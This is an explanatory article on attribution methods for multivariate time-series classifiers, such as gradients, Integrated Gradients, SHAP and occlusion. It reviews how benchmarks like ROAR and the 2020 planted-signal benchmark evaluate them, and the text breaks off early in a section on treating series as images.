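# Benchmarks of saliency and explanation methods for multivariate time series

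## Saliency maps for multichannel signals and the difficulty of checking them

A saliency map is a set of scores that rate how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the map has one score per pixel, and high scores show up as bright patches in a heatmap. Researchers now also make saliency maps for multivariate time series, which are sets of signals recorded over the same period, such as heart recordings, readings from motion sensors worn on the arms and legs, and the measurements a hospital monitor takes over many hours. The procedure that computes the scores is called an attribution method. It works on a trained model and leaves the model unchanged, so many papers call the explanation "post-hoc".

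The many attribution methods often disagree on the same model and input. Benchmarks are meant to show which methods to trust. Most of their difficulties arise because nobody has the correct map to compare with.

### A table in, a table out

A standard clinical electrocardiogram is a multichannel signal with twelve leads, each tracing the heart's voltage from a different angle. Ten seconds at 500 readings per second fill a table $X$ with $N = 12$ rows and $T = 5{,}000$ columns. Each row is a channel (many papers say "feature"), and each of the 60,000 cells $x_{i,t}$ holds the value of channel $i$ at time step $t$. A classifier computes a score $S_c(X)$ for every class $c$, such as right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. An attribution method then returns a second table $R(X)$ of the same shape, in which $R_{i,t}$ rates how much cell $x_{i,t}$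 contributed to $S_c(X)$.

Keeping a score for every channel matters more for multichannel signals than for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps for colour photographs by keeping only the largest of each pixel's three colour scores, since people rarely ask whether the red or green part of a pixel affected the classification. A cardiologist does want to know which lead affected it, so a saliency map for signals has to identify both the right moment and the right channel.

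Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, trained a neural network to recognise right bundle branch block and applied four attribution methods to one patient's recording. The four maps of the same decision differed markedly. One method marked a short, compact stretch of the trace, while another scattered its scores with no clear region. If the compact map is right, the network relied almost entirely on a single lead, although doctors also use criteria from other leads. A hospital would want to know that before using the network.

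### Five families of methods

The oldest of the common approaches takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each cell:

$$R_{i,t} = \frac{\partial S_c(X)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its input matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given input, and the derivatives are that function's weights. One backward pass computes all of them. Each derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out that this is different from explaining the decision. Derivatives show which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, but not what in the picture is evidence for a car.

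Gradient methods build on this derivative and repair some of its faults. One fault is noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount no viewer could see and found that the derivatives swung sharply. Their remedy was to add random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the input $n$ times and average the results:

$$R_{i,t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(X+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_{i,t}}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

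They saw little further change in the maps beyond about 50 samples.

Saturation is a different fault, and averaging over small noise does not cure it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, though the input is the whole reason the output is 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference table $\bar{X}$ whose values stand for "nothing there", often zeros. It averages the derivative along the straight line from the reference to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

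$$R_{i,t} = (x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_{i,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{X}+\alpha(X-\bar{X})\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to $S_c(X) - S_c(\bar{X})$, a property called completeness. DeepLIFT, which most of the benchmarks include, compares the activation of every unit in the network with its activation on the reference input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found it a fast and usually close approximation to Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply internal signals together, such as the LSTM, a recurrent network widely used for time series.

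Occlusion methods dispense with derivatives. They replace a cell with its reference value $r$, run the model again and record the difference:

$$R_{i,t} = S_c(X) - S_c\big(X_{[x_{i,t}=r]}\big)$$

Zeiler and Fergus did this to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of the image to see which ones the classifier relied on. The number is easy to interpret but slow to compute. Our heart recording would take 60,000 runs of the model, so in practice people cover a block of neighbouring cells at a time, and the size of the block influences the map. In a photograph that Ancona and colleagues tried, only the larger patches highlighted the main subject. Closely related methods include feature ablation, which replaces single cells or chosen groups of them, and feature permutation, which swaps in values from other recordings.

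Shapley methods take their rule from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Let $F$ be the set of all cells and $v(A)$ the model's output when only the cells in $A$ are present. The Shapley value of cell $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{A\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(A\cup\{j\})-v(A)\big]$$

The Shapley value of cell $j$ is the average change in the output when that cell is added to a table that starts empty and is filled one cell at a time, taken over all possible orders. With 60,000 cells there are too many orders to go through, so Shapley value sampling draws a few at random. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of faster approximations. KernelSHAP estimates the values with a weighted linear regression, and DeepSHAP (some papers write DeepLiftShap)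 builds them from DeepLIFT. A related method, GradientSHAP, averages gradients taken at random points between the reference and the input.

A model's input table must be complete, so an "absent" cell must still hold a value. Lundberg and Lee define $v(A)$ as the expected output given the known cells, and the usual shortcut fills in the absent cells as if all cells were independent. That assumption is hard to justify for a heartbeat sampled 500 times a second, where each reading nearly equals the one before it.

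Class activation methods compute importance from the internal feature maps of a convolutional network, which slides small filters over its input. Grad-CAM weights these maps by their influence on the class score and adds them up, and dCAM adapts the idea to score each channel separately. Learned-mask methods train a mask over the input, or a second network that produces one, until the mask isolates the cells that keep or change the prediction.

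### Two cells and three different answers

A detector that responds only when two signals rise together behaves roughly like a model whose output is the product of two cells, $S = x_1 x_2$. In this example, the cells have values 2 and 3, the reference value is zero, and the output is 6.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the gradient scores are 3 and 2. Setting either cell to zero makes the output zero, so occlusion gives 6 and 6. Integrated Gradients increases both cells from zero together, as $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The derivative for the first cell is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5 along the path, and multiplying by 2 gives 3. For the second cell the average is 1, and multiplying by 3 also gives 3. The Shapley value averages each cell's contribution over the two orders in which the cells can be added. Whichever cell is added first contributes nothing, because the other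 is still zero, and whichever is added second contributes 6, so each cell averages 3.

| Method | Score of the cell with value 2 | Score of the cell with value 3 | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 2 | change in output per small unit of change in the cell |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | loss when this cell alone goes to zero |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | share of the rise from 0 to 6 when both cells grow together |
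| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | share of that rise, averaged over orders of arrival |

(SmoothGrad gives 3 and 2 as well, since the noise averages out.)

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the other kind global, and illustrate the difference with a person whose capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The local attribution is the return on one more dollar, which is almost ten times as high for the second investment. The global attribution is the amount of the present capital that came from each investment. If the person put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, then \$105,000 came from the first and \$10,000 from the second, so the first now ranks higher.

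Occlusion and the Shapley value disagree for another reason. In the product, removing either cell costs 6 and removing both also costs 6, so two scores cannot match the individual effects and also add up to the joint effect. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from occlusion, Integrated Gradients and three related methods match the effect of removing every possible group of cells only when the model behaves linearly. For more complicated models, one score per cell cannot capture all of these effects. In their experiments, occlusion was best at finding the few cells that matter most on their own, while Integrated Gradients better captured the combined effect of many cells.

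Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two cells, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the cell with value 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other. Mathematical proofs have not settled the matter, because their conclusions depend on which properties a method is required to have. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with a certain set of desirable properties, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike.

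The choice of reference value also affects the scores and is easy to overlook. Changing it from 0 to 1 in the product example changes the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from 3 and 3 to 2 and 3, and the occlusion scores from 6 and 6 to 3 and 4. Integrated Gradients and single-cell occlusion give a score of zero to any cell that equals its reference, however the model uses that cell. Smilkov and colleagues noticed this effect in images, where a method that multiplies by the input can never highlight a black ball if black is coded as zero. The same can happen in a heart recording to a pause between beats, where the trace is flat at zero, even though the pause may be the important finding.

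### Nobody has the answer key

The methods cannot be ranked by comparing their maps with the true one. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what was important to the model would not need to estimate it. Sundararajan and colleagues had come to a similar view. When a map looks odd, the method may have failed, or the model may really use odd evidence. They could think of no empirical test that cleanly separated the two, so they turned to axioms.

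People judge saliency maps for photographs by eye when they have no ground truth. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledged that they had none, inspected 200 images to see whether the bright areas lay on the object. They also checked that in a picture with both a monkey and a spoon, the explanation for "monkey" highlighted the monkey. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that recognises a rooster by its comb, which anybody can verify at a glance. A time series often means nothing to a viewer without specialist training. Even a cardiologist, who can read the trace, has no everyday sense of what cell 3,112 of lead V2 should contribute.

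Visual inspection is unreliable for photographs too. Ancona and colleagues argue that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, and so penalise a method that accurately shows a network doing something unexpected. Viewers are judging plausibility, but a benchmark should measure faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model uses, whether or not that makes sense to anyone. Some methods whose maps look convincing produce much the same maps after the model's weights are scrambled. In the heart-recording case, the compact map from Turbé and colleagues picked out a feature that cardiologists themselves look for. This is encouraging, but it would show that the map is faithful only if networks had to use the same features as cardiologists.

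Researchers deal with the missing ground truth in two main ways. They build data in which they know which cells contain the information, or they remove the high-scored cells and see how the model's output changes.

### Planting the signal

In a planted-signal test, the experimenter fills tables with random noise and then alters a known block of cells according to the class, for instance by adding 1 for class A and subtracting 1 for class B. A model learns to tell the classes apart, an attribution method scores the cells, and the experimenter compares the high-scoring cells with the planted block. The usual measures are precision, the share of high-scoring cells that lie in the block, and recall, the share of the block's cells that score high. The test takes few resources, can be repeated, and doesn't depend on personal judgment.

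Its weakness is that the model could use all the planted cells but may not need to, as Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, whose benchmark relies on planted signals. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the block has 100 cells. A model that adds up just nine of those cells and looks at the sign of the sum will classify 99.9 per cent of cases correctly. A faithful map of that model highlights nine cells and gets a recall of 9 per cent, while a map that highlights the entire block gets a perfect score even though the model ignores 91 of its cells. Turbé and colleagues add that a model may also use information outside the planted block, in which case a faithful map loses precision as well.

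If the block always sits in the same place, one can find it without any model by subtracting the average class B table from the average class A table. This procedure would score very well on the test, but it would show only where the classes differ in the recordings and explain nothing about any classifier. An attribution method is supposed to show which of those differences a particular network uses. Samek and colleagues made a related distinction between explaining one prediction and feature selection, the older statistical task of finding the inputs that are informative across a whole dataset. A planted-signal test measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model relies on the planted cells, and experimenters need separate evidence that it does.

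### Removing the important cells

The removal test starts from the trained model, so it stays closer to the question of which inputs the model uses. Samek and colleagues developed it for images. They rank the pixels by score, replace the top-ranked ones with uninformative values, run the model again, and continue down the ranking. If the map is good, the model's output should fall quickly, and at least faster than it does with a control map of random scores. The test needs no planted signal, so it works on real recordings.

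Removing pixels in order of their saliency scores does not always show which method is better. Ancona and colleagues applied this test to a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A human judge might well prefer Integrated Gradients, because an empty middle is a good sign of a zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but the order reversed after about 20 removals, so the result depended on how many pixels were removed.

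The main objection is that the altered inputs no longer resemble the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. A model can make errors on a photograph with grey holes, or a heartbeat with a stretch of zeros, because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information was lost. In a smooth signal, the replacement also creates artificial jumps at both ends of the gap, and a network trained to detect steep slopes may respond to those.

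Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can be using ResNet-50, a standard image network that classified 76.68 per cent of test images correctly on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When they blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on images blanked out in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, which is only about 13 points below the original accuracy, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the images. Since random removal can lower accuracy this much, a steep fall after removing the "important" pixels is weak evidence that those pixels were important.

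### Retraining, and what it explains

Hooker and colleagues turned the retraining into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It starts with a trained model and an attribution map for every training and test image. In each image, it replaces the highest-scored pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent of the total, with the average value. It then trains a new model from scratch on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. Because the training and test inputs now look alike, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information. The team tested 18 estimators on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets, and repeated the training five times at every removal level. The popular methods did poorly. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages.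 Only two variants stood out, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging and one that takes their variance.

Because ROAR retrains the network, the model it tests is no longer the model that the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative for the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, however, the map may still be faithful. Suppose a network detects right bundle branch block from lead V1 alone, and a faithful map marks lead V1. ROAR deletes the marked cells and trains a new network, which learns to use lead V2, an electrode a few centimetres away on the same chest. Accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a poor grade. Hooker and colleagues knew of this redundancy problem and proposed removing more and more of the input until accuracy drops. Since all twelve leads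 record the same heart, much of the input may have to be removed before that happens.

Hooker and colleagues' own check of ROAR shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. They generated examples of 16 numbers each, only four of which carried the label, and added a shared random disturbance to all 16 in differing strengths. They then used the worst possible ranking, with the twelve uninformative numbers on top. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as those numbers were removed. With retraining, it held steady until 75 per cent of the numbers had gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. Yet a least-squares model fitted to such data will in general give weight to the twelve "uninformative" numbers, because they carry the disturbance and help the model subtract it from the other four. Removing them therefore harms that model, while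 a retrained model can do the subtraction with the four numbers left. In this case, removal without retraining correctly showed that the model relied on the twelve numbers, whereas ROAR showed that the label could be predicted without them.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that contrast one class with another, interprets ROAR the same way. It uses both tests, but reserves the plain removal test for judging a particular model and treats ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Turbé and colleagues go further and reject retraining for their purposes. They argue that two networks are similar only if they were trained on data with the same distribution, which ROAR deliberately changes.

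A faithful saliency map can fail the RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) test while an uninformative one passes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example in which the inputs are two coin flips and the label always equals the first. One map correctly reports which flip the model relies on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Another map marks the first flip every time, so it contains no information about the model. The second map still gets a better ROAR score, because deleting the first flip always removes the information needed to predict the label.

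In practice, the loophole favours blurred maps. Song and colleagues smoothed existing maps with a standard Gaussian filter, which has no access to the model and so cannot add knowledge about it. The smoothed maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark. The shape of the removed region was enough to produce the effect. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 per cent when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Song and colleagues worked only with images, but the same loophole exists for signals. A network can fill in a single missing reading from its neighbours but cannot fill in half a second of missing heartbeat, so a method that smears its scores along the time axis would probably score better under retraining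 whether or not it had found what the model uses.

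## The 2020 synthetic benchmark that found most methods close to random

Ismail and colleagues presented a widely used planted-signal test for multichannel data at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. They ran ten attribution methods on four kinds of neural network and concluded that the methods explain multivariate time series poorly, in many cases about as poorly as a random control. Other researchers have since reused the data and scores, and several have found problems with them.

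### Ten layouts and seven backgrounds

Every artificial recording is a table of 50 channels by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Ismail and colleagues fill it with background noise and choose a region of informative cells. They add a constant $\mu$ to every cell in the region if the recording belongs to the positive class, and subtract it if the recording belongs to the negative class. Usually $\mu = 1$, which is also the standard deviation of the simplest background. The region has ten possible layouts:

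| Layout | Where the informative cells lie | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | a block in the centre of the table | over 35% |
| Small middle box | a smaller block in the centre | under 10% |
| Moving middle box | a block whose place changes between recordings | over 35% |
| Small moving middle box | a smaller block whose place changes | under 10% |
| Rare time | most channels, during a brief window | under 5% |
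| Moving rare time | most channels, during a brief window that moves | under 5% |
| Rare feature | a few channels, for most of the recording | under 5% |
| Moving rare feature | a few channels for most of the recording, in a changing place | under 5% |
| Positional time | a fixed window for each class, in changing channels | not stated |
| Positional feature | fixed channels for each class, at changing times | not stated |

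In the two positional layouts, the class depends on where the shift is, not on its value. The rare layouts imitate anomalies, such as a jolt that briefly disturbs most sensors, or one sensor that gives abnormal readings for most of the recording.

Combining the ten layouts with seven backgrounds gives 70 datasets. The simplest background is independent Gaussian noise. The second is autoregressive, meaning each value depends on the one before, $X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and the third is a continuous-time version of the same process. Two more are noisy waves, one a plain sine wave and the other with randomly varying height and frequency. The last two are a non-linear process in which each value depends on about ten earlier ones, and a mixture of Gaussian processes, a standard way of generating random curves. Ismail and colleagues generate every channel separately, so the background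 in one channel carries no information about the background in another, which is rarely true of real recordings such as electrocardiograms.

They also included MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and they treated one axis as time, so the network receives each digit as 28 channels over 28 time steps.

### Four networks and ten methods

The four networks handle time differently. An LSTM reads the table one time step at a time and keeps a running memory. A variant with input-cell attention lets that memory draw on several time steps at once. A temporal convolutional network, or TCN, slides filters along the time axis, and a Transformer compares all time steps with one another.

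The attribution methods were plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP, feature occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling. They did not include class activation or learned-mask methods. For the random control, Ismail and colleagues picked one of the methods at random and shuffled its scores across the cells, so the control has the same mix of high and low scores as a real map, but in arbitrary places.

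The benchmark included only models that classified more than 95 per cent of cases correctly. This is sensible because a model with near-chance accuracy may not rely on the planted cells. However, some networks never learned some of the datasets, so the averages for different networks may not cover exactly the same datasets.

### Scores weighted by saliency

The usual removal test masks a fixed number of cells. Ismail and colleagues observed that saliency drops off roughly exponentially down the ranking, so two cells next to each other in rank can have very different scores. They therefore mask the cells that together hold a fixed share of the map's total saliency:

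1. Sort the cells by score, highest first.
2. Go down the list until the cells hold a share $d$ of the total.
3. Replace those cells with new values from the background process.
4. Run the trained network on the altered recordings and note its accuracy.
5. Repeat for $d$ = 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent.

Step 3 still causes some distribution shift, though probably much less than in blanked-out photographs. Ismail and colleagues argue that it causes none, because the new values come from the same process as the old ones. That is true of each cell taken alone, but the network was never trained on a box with holes in it, and the new values create artificial jumps in a smooth background.

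The masked cells are also the ones they compare with the planted region. Let $H_d$ be the cells masked at level $d$, and $G$ the informative cells. Precision and recall count each cell by its score $R$:

$$P(d)=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap G}R}{\sum_{H_d}R},\qquad Q(d)=\frac{\sum_{H_d\cap G}R}{\sum_{G}R}$$

AUP is the area under the precision curve as $d$ rises, AUR is the area under the recall curve, and AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Ismail and colleagues also compute these areas separately for time steps and for channels. A time step or channel counts as informative if any of its cells is informative.

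For example, the scores in a map of ten cells might add up to 100. The four informative cells score 40, 15, 4 and 2, and the other six score 25, 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Share of saliency masked | Cells masked | Saliency on informative cells among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 65% | 2 | 40 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 3 | 55 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10 | 61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

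At the 80 per cent level, the map includes only two of the four informative cells, but recall is already 0.90. The two missing cells scored 4 and 2, so they barely affect recall. Weighted recall therefore barely penalises a score near zero for an informative cell, which is the error it should detect.

The formulas have a further consequence. The masked cells hold a share $d$ of all saliency, and the informative cells hold a share $P(1)$, so

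$$Q(d)=d\,\frac{P(d)}{P(1)}$$

A perfect map puts all its saliency on informative cells, so its precision is 1 at every level, its recall equals $d$, and its AUR is 0.5. A random map's precision is lower but also roughly constant across levels, so its AUR is about 0.5 as well. AUR exceeds 0.5 only when the top of the ranking is more precise than the map as a whole. AUP is therefore more useful, because it distinguishes a perfect map from a random one and AUR does not.

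Later papers use the same abbreviations for different quantities. *TimeX++* (2024), which introduces an explanation method for time series, uses the definition from a 2021 paper by Crabbé and van der Schaar. In that paper, every score lies between 0 and 1, a cell is selected if its score reaches a threshold, and the areas average plain precision and recall over all thresholds. Figures from the two definitions are not comparable. For example, a map with 1 on every informative cell and 0 elsewhere has an AUR of 1 under the 2021 definition but 0.5 under the 2020 formulas.

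### Right moment, wrong channel

The choice of network had the largest effect on precision and recall, and Ismail and colleagues saw no clear distinction between the attribution methods. With the LSTM, masking the cells that a method ranked highest lowered accuracy no faster than masking random ones. No ranking of the methods held across all the networks.

The saliency maps tended to mark the right time steps but not the right channels within them. When one cell had a high score, almost every other channel at that time step did too, whatever its value. AUPR was higher for time steps than for channels. For channels, recall was very high and precision very low, as happens when a map marks nearly everything. On a heart recording, such a map would show the right heartbeat but not which lead mattered.

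Accuracy after masking turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of a map. In most cases the methods with the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Ismail and colleagues give these figures for the TCN, where "mean accuracy" is the area under the accuracy curve, and a lower value means a steeper fall:

| Method | Middle box: AUP | AUR | Mean accuracy | Moving box: AUP | AUR | Mean accuracy |
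|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.9 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.4 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.0 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.9 |

On the middle box, accuracy falls most steeply with SmoothGrad, which has the lowest precision, and least steeply with DeepSHAP, which has the highest. This may be partly because each step masks a set share of the saliency, however many cells that takes. If a map spreads its scores evenly over 2,500 cells, the first 10 per cent of saliency covers 250 cells. If a single cell holds a tenth of the saliency, the first step masks only that cell. Masking with a diffuse map removes more of the recording at each step, so accuracy can drop faster even though the map is less precise.

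On the moving box, accuracy barely fell until almost everything was gone. This can happen if the box is 30 by 30 cells, which would fit the stated share, the noise is independent, and a network adds up all 900 cells. After 90 per cent of the box is replaced with noise, the remaining 90 cells still shift the sum by 90, against a standard deviation of 30, and the network is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A good map can therefore identify most of the evidence, and removing that evidence can still leave accuracy unchanged. The smaller layouts reduce this problem, but with 100 informative cells, the same kind of network still keeps 99.9 per cent accuracy until about 70 of them are gone.

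### How close to random?

A random map's expected precision equals the share of informative cells, so its AUP in a normal-sized box should be a little over 0.35. The three TCN results for the middle box range from 0.300 to 0.344, slightly below that.

The comparison is approximate, because precision at the 0 per cent level is undefined (zero divided by zero), and neither the paper nor Ismail and colleagues' supplement specifies where the curve starts. If it starts at zero and straight lines join the points, a random map for a 36 per cent box gets 0.34. If the area covers only the levels from 10 per cent upwards, it gets 0.32. Either way, these methods are within a few hundredths of chance on the middle box. The moving-box results, from 0.229 to 0.288, look worse than chance, unless those averages also include the small moving boxes. The published table does not separate the two sizes.

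A later paper by three of the same researchers gives a less bleak picture for some networks. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, subtracted the random control's AUP from that of each method and averaged the difference over ten datasets from the benchmark. With ordinary training, the results were:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP | DeepSHAP |
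|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.110 | −0.083 | −0.097 | −0.088 | −0.098 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | 0.061 | −0.040 | 0.069 | −0.014 |

Only the Transformer row is close to random. On the TCN and the LSTM with attention, four of the six methods beat the control by about 0.19 or more, and plain gradient and SmoothGrad trail those four by over 0.12. So the methods differ, at least on networks whose maps carry some information. These results need not contradict the 2020 table. That table covers only two box layouts, and in the rare and small layouts a random map has a precision below 0.1, which leaves far more room to beat it.

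These results support the main 2020 finding about architecture. Moving any one method from its worst network to its best changes the result by 0.20 to 0.36, while changing the method on a fixed network changes it by at most 0.18.

Ismail and colleagues interpreted negative values as performance similar to random assignment. But the six LSTM values are all around −0.1, which suggests that the maps systematically highlighted the wrong place. The same group had earlier found that saliency in recurrent networks fades for early time steps, so high scores are concentrated near the end of the recording. In the 2021 paper, they repeated that experiment with the informative box placed early, in the middle or late. For a normally trained LSTM, precision and recall rose as the box moved later. A map that favours the last few steps will miss a box in the middle more often than a shuffled map.

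The attribution methods may not be at fault. If an LSTM retains little information from the early part of the recording, a faithful map should give that part low scores. To address this, the paper trained the network to give nearly the same output when the cells with the smallest gradients were replaced with random values. The time bias in the LSTM disappeared, but its average precision over the ten datasets stayed below that of the random control.

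### A signal that does not depend on time order

Turbé and colleagues object that the class signal is a static shift, which a network can learn from averages, whereas in real recordings the class usually depends on how values change over time. They also object that the network need not rely on the whole planted region, or on that region alone.

The two objections reinforce each other. Suppose the background is independent noise and a network adds up all 2,500 cells, then classifies by the sign of the total. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 50, and a 30-by-30 box shifts the total by 900, so the network is practically never wrong, even when the box moves. Its gradient is the same for every cell, so a faithful gradient map is flat, and its precision equals the share of informative cells, the same as the random control's. A near-random score on the box layouts could therefore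 come from a bad method or from a network that uses the whole table.

Values outside the box can also help a network detect the shift. In the autoregressive background, the value just before the box predicts what the first value inside it would have been without the shift. A good network could compare that prediction with the actual value, and a faithful saliency map would then mark the cell just before the box, which the benchmark labels as noise.

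Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues showed how little the task requires in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023). They built three smaller datasets of the same kind, with 20 channels, 100 time steps and pseudo-periodic, Gaussian and autoregressive backgrounds. The informative block covered ten channels and ten time steps, or 5 per cent of the cells, and was always in the same place. They then trained a ridge classifier, a linear model that treats the table as one long list of numbers and ignores their order in time.

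The ridge classifier got every test case right on all three datasets. ROCKET, a leading time-series classifier that applies thousands of random filters, reached 100, 93 and 87 per cent accuracy, and a residual network built for use with dCAM reached 100, 83 and 82 per cent. The ridge classifier's weights also made the best saliency map, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.0 on all three datasets, compared with 0.05 for random scores and 0.63, 0.35 and 0.06 for dCAM. Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these datasets to analyse either classifiers or explanations of time series.

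Their experiment is strong evidence that the data do not test whether a model or an explanation can handle order in time, but weaker evidence about attribution methods. The block never moves, so a single fixed map, such as the ridge weights, can match the ground truth. Two of the three networks behind the dCAM maps would also have failed the 95 per cent accuracy cutoff, so the poor maps may partly reflect poor networks. They also did not try the moving or positional layouts.

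Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, kept the 2020 benchmark's data design but used other scores. The tool has 60 datasets with one channel and 60 with several, all with series of 50 time steps. They tested explanations of a convolutional network and a small LSTM wherever the model's accuracy exceeded 90 per cent. One score is the share of top-ranked cells that fall in the planted region, and another is the share of all saliency that falls there, which is the 2020 weighted precision at the 100 per cent level.

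Explanations matched the planted cells less well on multichannel data than on single-channel data, and no method was consistently better than plain gradient and occlusion. That fits the 2020 result, although part of the gap may arise because a random map scores lower on multichannel data. If 30 of 50 time steps are informative in a single channel, a cell picked at random is informative 60 per cent of the time. If only 30 of 50 channels are informative during those steps, the figure falls to 36 per cent.

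### The referees' doubts and the case for a "unit test"

Referees had already raised some of these doubts in 2020, in reviews that NeurIPS published. One of the four referees of Ismail and colleagues' paper complained that six of the seven datasets in the submitted version were really images with one axis renamed as time. The referee suspected that the result about time and channels was due more to how the researchers had built the data than to the methods, and asked for proper temporal processes, such as Gaussian processes. Another referee wanted a comparison with simple masking. The published version has both, but the planted signal is still a rectangle or stripe of shifted values, so the changes only partly address the complaint. Two referees also wanted a theoretical explanation of why the methods fail.

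The meta-review, the conference's summary of the referees' discussion of Ismail and colleagues' paper, welcomed data with a known answer and agreed that synthetic results may not carry over to real recordings. It suggested treating the datasets as a kind of "unit test", which in programming is a small check that a component must pass before anyone relies on it. It also credited the paper with trying to show real-world relevance through brain scans. That experiment showed only that saliency falls off down the ranking in brain scans as it does in the artificial data, and did not check whether any of the maps were right.

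These datasets are better used as unit tests than for ranking methods. A method that cannot locate a constant shift in a block of noise, on a network that demonstrably relies on that block, is unlikely to do better on heartbeat recordings. Unless the network has been shown to rely on the block, a low score might be due to the network rather than the method.

The finding about time and channels is harder to explain away this way, at least for layouts that stay in place. When the informative box is fixed in the middle, some channels never carry class information. Ismail and colleagues generated all the channels independently, so those channels cannot help the network subtract noise from the others, and it has no good reason to use them. Yet the maps gave them high scores at informative time steps. Ismail and colleagues proposed a rescaling step as a remedy, but they call the exact mathematical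 mechanism an open question. Their main clue to the cause was that the maps became clearer when a network received the same table as an image.

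## Why treating the series as an image gave clearer maps

Two comparisons in the 2020 benchmark produced clearer maps. In the first, Ismail and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on the middle-box data. Its filters slide along both the time and channel axes, while the TCN's slide along time only. The image network's maps highlighted the box. The TCN's maps found the right time steps but highlighted most of the channels at those steps.

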